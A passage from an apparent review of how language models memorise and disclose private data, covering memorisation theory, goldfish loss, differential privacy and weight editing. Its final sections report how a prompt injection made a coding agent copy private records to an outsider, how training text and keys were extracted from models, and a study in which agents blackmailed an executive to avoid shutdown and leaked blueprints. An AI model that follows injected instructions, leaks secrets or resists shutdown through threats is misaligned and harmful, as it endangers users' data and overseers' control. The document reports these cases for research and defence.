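The researchers conclude that in these settings, successful learners must memorise "exactly those parts of the data that are most likely to be sensitive". However, the settings are narrow, as the number of examples has to be small relative to the number of sources. With enough examples from every source, there are no singletons and a much smaller model is sufficient. The proofs also assume that the sources are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for natural language. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025)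 also argues that certain tasks with only one relevant example require memorisation. According to the 2025 survey, it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets.

### Combining and rephrasing memorised facts

In Feldman's theory, a stored example helps with new examples of the same kind. It may also help with inputs unlike anything in the training set, if the model can combine what it has stored. Zhou, Ma and Ge tested this in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) by training networks to add up the values of three images, most of them handwritten digits. They gave ten unfamiliar characters the values 0 to 9 and showed the networks each character only once. The test items contained two of these characters, which had never appeared together in training.

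Three designs that processed each image separately did well when they memorised the training data, with test losses between 0.14 and 0.18. The researchers then prevented memorisation with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The training loss rose only slightly, but the test losses rose to between 0.64 and 2.87. A fourth design, which mixed the three images together from the first layer, had a loss of about 23 with or without weight decay. Memorisation helped only the networks whose structure let them reuse the stored values.

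This comparison doesn't isolate memorisation, because weight decay also limits a network in other ways. The test reused the exact character images from training, so the networks had to recall and add but not recognise new handwriting. Zhou and colleagues point out that their networks are small and that memorisation can hurt when a rare example is mislabelled.

In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) invented facts, such as who somebody's mother is, and trained language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on the bare pairs of names, joined by a meaningless token. After 20 passes over 100 facts per relation, the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-1.5B answered ordinary questions about them correctly 36% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned it for one pass on half the facts, each phrased as a normal question or statement. Its accuracy on the other half was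 then 76%.

More rote learning in the first stage made the second stage work better. For facts about who wrote which book, accuracy on new phrasings was 35% after 3 passes of rote learning, 89% after 6 and 98% after 10. The evidence that rote learning helps with reasoning is much weaker. When a question required combining two facts, accuracy was 14% after 5, 10 or 15 passes and 36% after 20. It was 95% when the model was given both facts in the prompt.

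These results matter for personal data because a name and a phone number form the same sort of pair as a name and a mother. If a model has memorised many such pairs in a directory's format, a little fine-tuning on a few of them might make it possible to retrieve the rest with ordinary questions. Wu and colleagues didn't test phone numbers, but they found that fine-tuning can make a model use memorised facts in harmful ways. After a model had learned 100 mother-and-child pairs, they trained it on 50 false statements that the mother was abusing the child. It then generated the same accusation about the other 50 pairs, while still answering the original question correctly.

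Models may also use some of the same internal computations for memorisation and general ability. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models to add four-digit numbers, with wrong answers in 5% of the training examples. The models learned to add almost perfectly and memorised the wrong answers. For the wrongly labelled sums, the researchers could read the first digit of the correct answer from an intermediate layer about half the time, before the final layer replaced it with the memorised one. In a second task, the models had to combine two facts about people, using the first to identify the person the second was about. They still used that person's identity when producing a memorised wrong answer, and deleting traces of it from their internal state made recall worse.

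The two findings support different claims. Du and colleagues' experiments suggest that someone who tries to disable recall could accidentally damage reasoning, but they don't show that memorising wrong answers made the models any better at addition.

### Facts that no pattern determines

A language model also receives questions whose answers it has never seen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse what happens when the answer is an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, that nobody could infer from other facts. They told DeepSeek-V3 to give one author's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

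They proved a lower bound on how often a model makes such errors, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, and *s* is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is zero if the statements to which the model assigns high probability are as common in its output as in the training text. If *s* is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the model must err at least 18% of the time.

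The bound applies even to a model that has stored every singleton, because the singletons are used to estimate how much is missing from the training text. If many birthdays appear exactly once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the second share from the first. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated learner can get close to the bound. Its error rate is what one would expect from a model that recalls every fact it has seen and guesses the rest. A model that fails to store the singletons has to guess those as well.

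This analysis extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) restates the earlier result that a calibrated model invents facts at roughly the rate at which facts are missing from the training text.

Kalai and colleagues use birthdays as their example, but the same reasoning applies to private phone numbers. A number with ten random digits has ten billion possible values, so a guess is almost never right. Unlike an invented birthday, a phone number that a model invents for a named person may be in service, and a stranger will then get the calls, even if their number was never in the training text.

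A model can avoid both disclosure and invention by declining to answer. This is possible because the bound applies to calibrated models. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, but later training can push it towards admitting ignorance instead, which increases δ. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a wrong guess scores no worse than admitting ignorance. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, and answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

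### How far the argument covers keys and phone numbers

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, but next-token prediction can be described in the same terms, with the preceding text as the input and the next token as the label. A ten-digit number is then a short series of labels. The theorem can apply to strings if storing a label helps with other inputs of the same kind, an explicit condition that Feldman calls coupling.

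The only other inputs of the same kind as a random key are copies of that key, so storing it doesn't help a model predict any other key. If a key appears on one web page and is never copied, a model gains nothing on new text by memorising it. But the widely copied WalkScore key will probably appear in next month's web pages too, so a model that has stored it is better at predicting web text, though hardly any user would benefit.

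Whether storing such a string counts as accuracy therefore depends on the test. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026), Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová study a mathematical model in which most training labels follow a rule, the rest are random, and the learner isn't told which are which. If the test covers only the rule, the random labels are ordinary noise, and a penalty on large weights can help the learner learn the rule while worsening its recall of the random labels. If the test also covers the random labels, the learner has to store them. The simplest classifier they studied could not do well on the rule and the random labels at once, but some models with a lot of spare capacity could.

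A developer who doesn't want a model to recite keys can treat them as noise. The necessity results give little reason to keep keys in the training data, because they depend on the learner being unable to tell useful details from useless ones, which Brown and colleagues call a crucial ingredient of their proofs. Many keys can be identified as useless before training, because a scanner can recognise them by their format and replace them with a placeholder.

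Phone numbers are harder to exclude on these grounds. A small clinic's number may appear on only one page, and a user might reasonably ask for it. A tenant's private number may also appear on only one page, in the same format, next to a name. Both numbers are arbitrary, so a model would score better on a test of either one if it had stored it. The theory explains why a learner that can't tell the two apart would have to store both, but it doesn't show that storing the tenant's number is desirable.

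## What models lose when verbatim recall is suppressed

Feldman argued that accurate learning sometimes requires storing single examples. If so, preventing a model from storing them should make it less accurate. Researchers can test this by changing the training data, the loss, the training procedure or the finished weights so that a model reproduces less of its training text, then checking which other scores fall.

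### Removing duplicates

Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so the simplest intervention is to delete repeated text before training. *Beyond the Black Box* summarises two studies from 2022. Lee and colleagues found that models reproduced training text less often after deduplication. Kandpal and colleagues retrained models without the repeated sequences and found that privacy risk fell significantly.

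Deduplication seems to help models more than it harms them. According to the same survey, models trained on heavily filtered and deduplicated web pages could outperform models trained on hand-picked collections. A method called D4, which also drops documents with similar meanings, sped up training and improved accuracy. These gains come partly from filtering and selection, not just deduplication. But a model can learn most of the useful information on a page from one copy.

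A model can also piece together a passage from several partly overlapping versions, and a search for identical text would leave those versions in the training data. Deduplication also doesn't help with a key that appears only once.

Rabin and colleagues compared two releases of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The newer release was trained on code that had been more strongly deduplicated and filtered for personal data. On ordinary programming and mathematics tasks, with ten attempts each, the older model reproduced a sensitive string in 0.54% of cases and the newer one in 0.1%. But when the researchers built prompts from the training data to extract particular strings, the success rate rose by 29%, to 2.41%.

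For keys, this rise is partly due to a smaller number of prompts. The most successful type of prompt extracted a key 19 times from the older model and 21 times from the newer one. The rate rose from 0.95% to 3.54% because the newer data contained far fewer keys to ask about, which left roughly 590 prompts instead of 2,000. The filter may have removed mostly keys that the model would not have stored anyway. The developers also changed several things at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of deduplication.

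Developers sometimes have to repeat training data, for example in languages with little text. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, measured how much the resulting memorisation harms prediction. As training continues, the loss on new text falls to a minimum and then rises again. Replacing random tokens in the input removed about 60% of this rise in the controlled tests where it helped, and about a third of it on Korean and Japanese web text. It lowered the final loss on nine of ten real datasets. On the Korean and Japanese text, it had a much smaller effect on the minimum loss, so a developer who stops training at the minimum has less to gain.

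*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation using a simplified setting. Each training sequence contains a detail unique to it and a feature that also helps with other sequences. Ordinary training can reach the lowest training loss by relying almost entirely on the unique detail. Masking part of the input makes the model rely more on the shared feature and improves its predictions on new text, and larger models gain more.

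### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed a small change to the training objective:

goldfish loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Gᵢ is 1 if token *i* counts towards the loss and 0 if the training program leaves it out, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still uses an omitted token as context for later ones, but never learns to predict it at that position. When the model later generates the passage, it has to guess the omitted token, and a wrong guess usually makes the output diverge from the memorised text.

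A fixed calculation on the preceding *h* tokens decides whether to omit the next one from the training loss, so the program always omits the same tokens from identical passages. A fresh random choice on every pass would fail, because each token would eventually count. The program omits one token in *k* on average, where *k* is a second setting.

Hans and colleagues first tried to force memorisation by training a model with 7 billion weights on 100 Wikipedia articles for 100 passes. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss, and none with the goldfish loss at *k* = 4. They then trained smaller models on 20 billion tokens that included 2,000 Wikipedia passages, each repeated 50 times. With *k* at 3 or 4, the models' continuations were mostly no closer to the original passages than the continuations of a model that had never seen them.

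The goldfish models showed no systematic loss on standard benchmarks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, adding the Wikipedia passages to the training data raised the goldfish models' scores as much as an ordinary model's. The goldfish models had evidently learned from text that they couldn't recite. Training them took more computing, because a quarter of the tokens were left out of the training loss. A model had to process 26.7 billion tokens for 20 billion to count towards the loss.

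The largest published use of the method is in Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Swiss team trained them on 15 trillion tokens, omitting 2% from the loss. The team inserted passages from old books into the training data, each between 1 and 128 times. They then prompted the models with the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens with the original. They scored the match with Rouge-L, the share of the original's tokens that reappear in the same order. The average score stayed at about 0.18, whether a passage had appeared 128 times or never.

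*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that, in this kind of test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the standard loss scored above 0.95 on most passages after 128 exposures, while goldfish models stayed below 0.4. *Democratizing AI* (2025) found that the method also worked in further training of a 405-billion-parameter model. Recall still rose slightly, probably because the model had already memorised some of the omitted tokens in its original training.

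In the Apertus team's smaller comparison runs, an 8-billion-parameter goldfish model beat its ordinary counterpart on nearly every benchmark. But some of these tests could hardly have detected a loss of knowledge. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the goldfish model scored 27.0% and the ordinary one 24.5%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing.

#### Short strings

The goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss, protects long passages much better than short strings. Hans and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts each memorised token with a probability of 99.9% and guesses each omitted token correctly 95% of the time. If a third of the tokens are omitted, the chance of reproducing 256 tokens exactly falls from 77% to 1%, but the chance of reproducing 16 tokens falls only from 98% to 75%.

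Random digits are harder to guess than words, so an omitted digit does protect a phone number to some extent. But in a string this short, the program may not omit any. If every character is one token, the chances that the whole string stays in the loss are as follows:

| String | One token in 4 omitted | One token in 50 omitted (Apertus) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number of 10 digits | 6% | 82% |
| Key of 40 characters | 0.001% | 45% |

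Even when one digit of a phone number is missing, a caller needs to try at most ten numbers. The protection is weaker still if the number appears on several pages. Apertus decides whether to omit each token based on the 50 tokens before it, so a phone number that follows different text on each page can lose a different digit each time, or none.

The same weakness explains the failures the Apertus team found. Of 10,672 test passages, 22 scored 0.7 or higher, and all came from widely copied works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. Web versions of these works break lines differently from the planted versions, so different tokens are omitted.

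The book test is therefore weak evidence that a model won't reproduce phone numbers. A ten-token number makes up 2% of a 500-token continuation, so reproducing it would barely change the score. The team also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with placeholders, but their list doesn't include phone numbers. They skipped this step for code and mathematical text because detectors produce too many false positives there.

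A goldfish model also keeps other traces of its training text. Hans and colleagues tested whether someone who already has a passage could tell that it was in the training data. A compression-based measure still identified well over 60% of the training passages at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Searching through many possible continuations recovered more text than greedy decoding, especially when fewer tokens had been omitted. For fine-tuning, *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) found that the goldfish loss alone reduced memorisation less than combining it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

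Developers could choose which tokens to omit based on their content. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses a classifier to label unwanted tokens, then either leaves them out of the loss or replaces them with a placeholder. This filtering is meant to control what a model can do, and was tested on biomedical benchmarks. Either option would also suit keys and private phone numbers if a detector could find them.

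### Differential privacy

The goldfish loss comes with no guarantee. Differential privacy does, because it limits mathematically how much any one example can change the model. Take a dataset D and a copy D′ in which one example is blank. For every set S of possible models, the training method must satisfy

Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

and the same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding the limit.

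The usual method of differentially private training computes the gradient for each example separately, shrinks any that exceed a fixed length, sums them and adds random noise. The noise hides a phone number that appears in a single example, but not a pattern that appears in thousands, because those examples all push the weights in the same direction.

Google trained a model with a billion parameters this way from the beginning. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, give its guarantee as ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose that a model trained without a certain sequence would answer a given prompt with a particular ten-digit number once in ten billion times. For a model trained with that sequence, the probability is at most

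e² × 10⁻¹⁰ + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

which is still less than one in a billion.

This calculation holds only if the number appears in one sequence. Google's team sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate example. Applying the inequality once per copy gives a limit of about one in 7,000 for seven copies. With twelve copies the limit exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. A key on thousands of pages gets no formal protection, although noise may still make it harder to learn. As Hans and colleagues point out, the goldfish loss can resist memorisation of a document that appears many times if it omits the same tokens each time.

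Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, object more broadly to this choice of unit. Differential privacy protects records with clear borders, but people's private information also appears in what others write. If Alice messages Bob about her divorce and Bob messages Charlie about it, deleting all of Alice's messages still leaves her information in Bob's message to Charlie.

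In practice, VaultGemma's recall was too low to detect. Sinha and colleagues prompted it with 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared the next 50. They found no exact copies and no close ones, while every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy reproduced some passages. (Zero in a million is compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million.)

The loss of ability was large. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four benchmarks:

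| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |

HellaSwag, ARC-Easy and SIQA are multiple-choice tests, so random guessing earns 25% to 33%. With that subtracted, VaultGemma's score is about 28% of Gemma 3's on TriviaQA, 39% on HellaSwag, 58% on ARC-Easy and 81% on SIQA. Factual recall falls most, but other abilities also fall considerably. Some of the gap may instead come from the newer method Google used to train Gemma 3.

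Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, compared VaultGemma with a closer match, Gemma 2 2B, which has the same training mixture but twice as many parameters. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B. The largest GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training data predates the Wikipedia articles.

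Differential privacy can stop a model from learning common facts as well as rare ones. Ramesh and colleagues trained the original small GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. Without differential privacy, it learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε at 13 or below, it learned none, even those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. This threshold probably doesn't carry over to large training runs, where much bigger batches make the noise less harmful. VaultGemma, for example, has an ε of 2 and still answers some trivia questions.

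When a private model lacks a fact, it often states something false. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise added for privacy spreads probability over more tokens, including wrong ones.

### Editing the finished weights

Another approach leaves training unchanged and removes the parts of the weights that recall seems to use. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) finds these parts by measuring the curvature of the loss, or how sharply it bends as the weights move in a given direction.

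The loss on a single memorised passage curves sharply along some directions in weight space, because a small change to the weights along them ruins the recitation. Each passage depends on different directions, so when the loss is averaged over a large body of text, it is nearly flat along the directions used for recitation. It stays moderately curved along directions that are used for many kinds of text.

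The researchers ran about 20 million tokens of training text through OLMo-2 7B, a later OLMo model, and recorded the inputs and gradients at its weight matrices. From these they split each matrix W into components. Each component pairs an output direction uᵢ with an input direction vⱼ and has an estimated curvature. They kept the most curved components, up to a chosen share of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero:

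edited W = Σ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) uᵢ vⱼᵀ, summed over the pairs they kept

In one layer, the flattest half of the input directions was 23% more active on memorised passages than on other text, and the most curved tenth was 26% more active on the other text. Curvature therefore partly separates memorised passages from other text.

The edit suppressed recitation even of passages the researchers had not targeted. It did so more effectively than BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that works from a list of passages to forget, and the edited model also predicted text better than one edited with BalancedSubnet.

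Arithmetic and answering factual questions from memory consistently got worse. Logical reasoning did not decline and sometimes improved. The model could still answer factual questions when the prompt contained the answer.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and factual recall both depend on specialised directions that little other text uses, whether or not the model memorised the particular examples. An edit that removes rarely used directions would therefore damage both, so the drop in arithmetic performance doesn't prove that the model had been reciting memorised sums. A more selective edit might preserve arithmetic, but preserving useful phone numbers would be harder because the model probably stores them in much the same way as private ones.

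*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) describes a narrower intervention, which acts only at positions in the text that trigger it. In Pythia-2.8B, one version cut the rate at which memorised passages were reproduced by 49 percentage points and changed 3.3% of correct tokens. With a simpler version, 8.5% of the test passages were still reproduced exactly, and this rose only to 8.9% when the intervention skipped all numbers. A method can break up memorised passages and leave the numbers in them intact, so a lower rate of copied passages doesn't show that phone numbers are gone.

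### Keeping facts in an external database

A developer could also keep exact facts out of the weights and let the model look them up. The hospital's number would be stored in a database, and a program would insert it into the prompt when a user asked for it. The operator could then correct the number, delete it or check who was asking, none of which is easy when the number is spread across billions of weights.

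The curvature experiments give this idea some support, because the edited model became worse at recalling facts but could still use those in its prompt. The model Wu and colleagues tested was also far better at combining two facts from its prompt than from memory. Neither study tested phone numbers in a database.

An external database doesn't guarantee privacy. Brown, Lee and colleagues cite nearest-neighbour language models, which retrieve samples directly from their training data and outperform conventional models. A private number in that data would be as easy to retrieve as any other text. Developers can also apply differential privacy to the database, but Ramesh and colleagues note that the guarantee is hard to maintain over many queries. The database helps only if the developer also removes the numbers from the training text, because otherwise the model may memorise them.

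### Three meanings of "capability"

Whether these interventions remove a capability depends on what "capability" means. It can mean something the model does that its users want, an ability measured by a test, or something a determined user can elicit even if it never appears in normal use. Cooper and Grimmelmann used the last sense when they called memorisation a capability latent in the model.

Tests of normal use can understate a model's capability to recall sensitive strings. The newer OLMo model almost never regurgitated one during ordinary tasks, but with targeted prompts and ten attempts, the rate was about 24 times higher.

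#### Recall as an ability

Recall can be seen as an ability because people need exact strings, such as the right function name for a programmer or the right phone number for a patient. When Google limited recall with differential privacy, the general-knowledge score fell further than any other in the table above. Rabin and colleagues write that in some uses, memorisation of non-sensitive data is "a feature, not a bug".

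The goldfish models lost the ability to recite long passages but kept their benchmark scores. Much verbatim recall therefore seems to add nothing that those benchmarks measure. When people need exact strings, a database could supply them.

This reply is convincing for passages but much less so for phone numbers. A model can forget the wording of an encyclopedia article and keep its facts, because many other sentences express the same facts. A phone number can't be paraphrased, so a model that loses the exact string has lost the fact. The goldfish benchmarks therefore can't show that models can do without recalling numbers.

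#### Recall as a defect

Others treat memorisation as an error in learning. Shin and Kim count it as one of three sources of loss on new text, and deduplication can reduce recall while improving the model. On this view, a developer who trains a model to write and reason never wanted it to store anyone's personal data, and should prevent this during training.

The process that lets a model recite personal data also produces answers that users want. A model can give a hospital's phone number from memory only if it has stored it, and nobody would call that correct answer a malfunction. The evidence that memorisation harms prediction comes mainly from heavily repeated data. It doesn't show that a model would be better off without rare facts, and the results for VaultGemma suggest it would be worse off.

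#### Recall as an ability that is hazardous for some content

A third view is that recall is one ability and its danger depends on the content. Brown, Lee and colleagues point out that a private person's phone number is sensitive, while a company's is harmless. This view fits the experiments best, because methods that suppress recall without regard to content, such as differential privacy and the curvature edit, remove useful facts along with private ones.

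The strongest objection to this view is practical, because a developer has to label strings before training and some labels will be wrong. Brown, Lee and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can specify private information formally enough to remove it. This doesn't make the view false, but it does make it hard to apply to phone numbers. The view is easier to apply to keys, which a scanner can often recognise.

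#### Four strings compared

The three senses give different answers for strings that look alike:

| String | Useful service? | Measured ability? | What can a determined user gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's switchboard number | Yes, while the number is current | Yes, on a test of factual recall | Nothing that the hospital doesn't publish |
| Private mobile number | Hardly ever | Yes, on the same test | A way to reach or harass the owner |
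| Live key | No | Yes, on an extraction test | Use of the owner's account |
| Sample key from documentation | Slightly, in example code | Yes, on the same extraction test | Nothing |

The middle column is the same for all four, so a recall score alone can't show whether a model has a valuable skill or a dangerous one. The answers in the other columns can change while the model's weights stay the same. If the hospital gets a new number, the model's exact recall of the old one misleads users. If a service cancels a key, a user who extracts it gains no access.

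For the private mobile number and the live key, the most important question is whether a determined user can elicit them. An attacker who can recognise or check the right answer needs only one success, so a model that produces the string once in a thousand attempts still has the dangerous capability, even if it scores close to zero on an ordinary test.

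## How stored data comes out, and what makes a disclosure malicious

When a chatbot gives a stranger somebody's private phone number, the model may have memorised the number in training, or the chatbot may have found it on a web page, read it in an uploaded file or made it up. The number alone doesn't show where it came from or whether anyone meant harm, and prevention depends on both. For instance, training a model with differential privacy doesn't stop the chatbot from looking up a number.

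### Where the information came from

A model's context is all the text it receives when it runs, including the user's prompt, connected files, earlier messages and any notes the chatbot has saved about the user. The weights hold what the model stored in training. Information about a person can come from either, and in other ways too:

| Source | What happens | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model reproduces a string it memorised in training | It completes an old directory entry with a tenant's mobile number |
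| Context | The model repeats something from the prompt or a connected file | An office assistant quotes a colleague's home address from a payroll file |
| Live web search | A search tool fetches a page and adds its text to the context | A chatbot finds a caretaker's number on a residents' noticeboard |
| Inference | The model works out a fact that no source states | It names the street in a holiday photo |
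| Invention | The model generates a plausible string | It makes up a number for a bakery, and the number belongs to a stranger |

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, sort privacy incidents partly by the role the model plays. In regurgitation it serves as a data store, and in other incidents as an agent, an inference engine or a search engine. Their search engine example is ChatGPT's research tool, which found the name of someone's pet cat, a detail websites often ask for before resetting a password, in a comment hidden in a web page's code. In one example of inference, from April 2025, people uploaded photos of dimly lit bars and street corners to ChatGPT, which often named the places correctly.

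Their classification also covers leaks that do not directly involve the model. In January 2025, for example, security researchers found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database with over a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. But the classification does not cover invented data, although a phone number that a model makes up can belong to a real person.

### Who meant harm

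A disclosure is malicious only if a person or a model acts in order to harm someone or to gain from the release. The source of the information doesn't settle this, as a few cases show:

| Case | Source | Who meant harm |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer asks for sample code and gets a stranger's key | Weights | Nobody |
| A thief questions a model to obtain memorised keys | Weights | The user |
| An auditor does the same and reports the result to the developer | Weights | Nobody |
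| A stalker asks a chatbot to find someone's address | Live web search | The user |
| A customer hides instructions in a message, and an office agent obeys them and copies out private records | Context | The customer |
| Someone plants training text that makes a model reveal its files when it sees a trigger phrase | Context | The person who tampered with training |
| An agent threatens to reveal an affair it read about in an email | Context | The model |

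A thief and an auditor may send the same prompts, so extraction is not malicious in itself. When an attacker tampers with the training data, the model learns only to respond to a trigger, and the files it then leaks can be new ones it receives years later. Such leaks are easy to mistake for memorisation because the attacker acts on the training data.

Harm can also begin before training. Brown, Lee and colleagues note that people sometimes publish text specifically to violate someone else's privacy, for example by posting that person's address to invite harassment. If a model memorises the post and later repeats the address in response to an innocent question, the malice came from the person who posted it, not from the user or the model.

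Saying that a model "meant" to disclose information is a claim here about its behaviour, not its inner life. A model discloses information as a means to an end if it does so when the disclosure serves its goal and stops when the disclosure would achieve nothing. An experimenter can test this by changing whether disclosure serves the model's goal.

### Memorised strings in ordinary use and under attack

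A model can regurgitate memorised data to an innocent user without any special prompt. This happened in the GPT-3 samples that OpenAI published, and in a small share of the ordinary programming tasks that Rabin and colleagues gave to OLMo. The user may not notice. For example, a programmer might mistake a suggested key for a placeholder and paste it into a program, which would then use a stranger's account.

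A hostile user can extract much more. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, which they confirmed against a large collection of public web text. The attack made the model stop behaving like a chat assistant and produce training text about 150 times as often as in normal use. Of 15,000 outputs the researchers checked, 16.9% contained memorised personal data.

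GPT-3.5 Turbo had no search tool, so the passages came from its weights. The percentages describe one attack on a model that OpenAI has long since replaced. But the result still matters for how developers test newer models, because training GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave as an assistant had made it recite far less without removing the memorised text.

#### Keys from commercial models

*Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026) reports an attack that recovers keys from a model's generated text without access to the probabilities behind it. The researchers first tested it on three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights, which they had fine-tuned on code containing 100 keys for each of five services.

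Taking each model's most likely continuation recovered an average of 28 to 44 of the 100 keys per service, depending on the model. The new attack recovered 35 to 49. These rates are weak evidence about keys in pretraining data, because the researchers had just trained the models on a small set of code full of keys. Most of the key-like strings the models produced were invented. With prompts that differed only slightly from ordinary code, about 24% of the plausible candidates for Google keys were real, compared with 2% of those for OpenAI keys.

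They then tried the attack on three models already in use. OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 returned one key for DeepSeek's service, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 returned two, and Alibaba's Qwen3-27B returned two DeepSeek keys and one Google key. The researchers found all six keys on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.

The most likely explanation for these matches is recall from the weights, because a model couldn't plausibly produce a long random key by chance. However, in describing the test, Zhao and colleagues don't say whether web search and other tools were off, and a coding agent that can search GitHub could have fetched the same strings. They also present the six keys as examples without giving the number of attempts, so we can't calculate a success rate. For ethical reasons, they did not try the keys, some or all of which may have been cancelled long ago.

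### Leaks from the context

A chatbot can reveal private information that was never in its training data. Mireshghallah and Li cite an attack that General Analysis, a security firm, demonstrated in 2025 on a test project filled with dummy data. Cursor, a coding agent, had full access to the project's Supabase database. When it read a support message written as if by an outside customer, it followed the instructions inside, fetched the supposedly private data and wrote it into the support ticket, where the customer could read it. Against a real company, the same attack could expose the entire database.

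Security specialists call this prompt injection. It works because a model receives its operator's instructions and a stranger's message as one stream of text, and it may follow either. The programmer Simon Willison has named three conditions that together make it dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them blocks this kind of theft. If the support agent had been unable to write anything an outsider could read, the records would not have leaked.

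Context leaks also happen without an attacker. Some chatbots save notes about their users and use them in later conversations. If one answers by voice on a crowded train, it can read out private details its user mentioned weeks before. In a 2023 test of whether models share information only in ways that suit the setting where they received it, GPT-4 revealed private information inappropriately 39% of the time and ChatGPT 57% of the time. Both models are old, but the test shows that a model can follow a conversation well and still misjudge who should hear about it.

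Leaks from a model's context are easier to stop than leaks from its weights, because the operator can delete the file that contains the data or restrict access to it. A memorised key is stored in the weights, so there is no separate file to delete.

### Disclosure as a means to an end

In June 2025, the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues), an experiment in which models used private information as leverage. The researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model ran as an agent, meaning it could send messages and take other actions without asking for approval.

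In the main version, the agent's instructions told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. The company's emails then gave it three pieces of news. The company was changing its strategy in a way that conflicted with this goal, an executive was going to shut the agent down at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it, and the same executive was having an affair. The researchers counted how often the agent threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. They ran the scenario 100 times per model, with these results for five of the models:

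| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% |

In a control version, the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict with the agent's goal. The affair was still in the emails, but no model used it. This is the best evidence that the threats were purposeful, since an agent that tended to repeat whatever it had read would have mentioned the affair in both versions.

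Memorisation played no part in the agent's email. The researchers had invented the company, the executive and the affair, so no training text could have contained them, and everything the agent used as leverage was in its context. Methods that reduce recall, such as removing duplicate training text or leaving tokens out of the loss, would therefore not have prevented the email.

Blackmail is strictly a threat to disclose, and the executive already knew about the affair. In another scenario from the same study, some models did release information. They sent confidential blueprints, which were also in the context, to a rival company whose aims matched the models' instructions.

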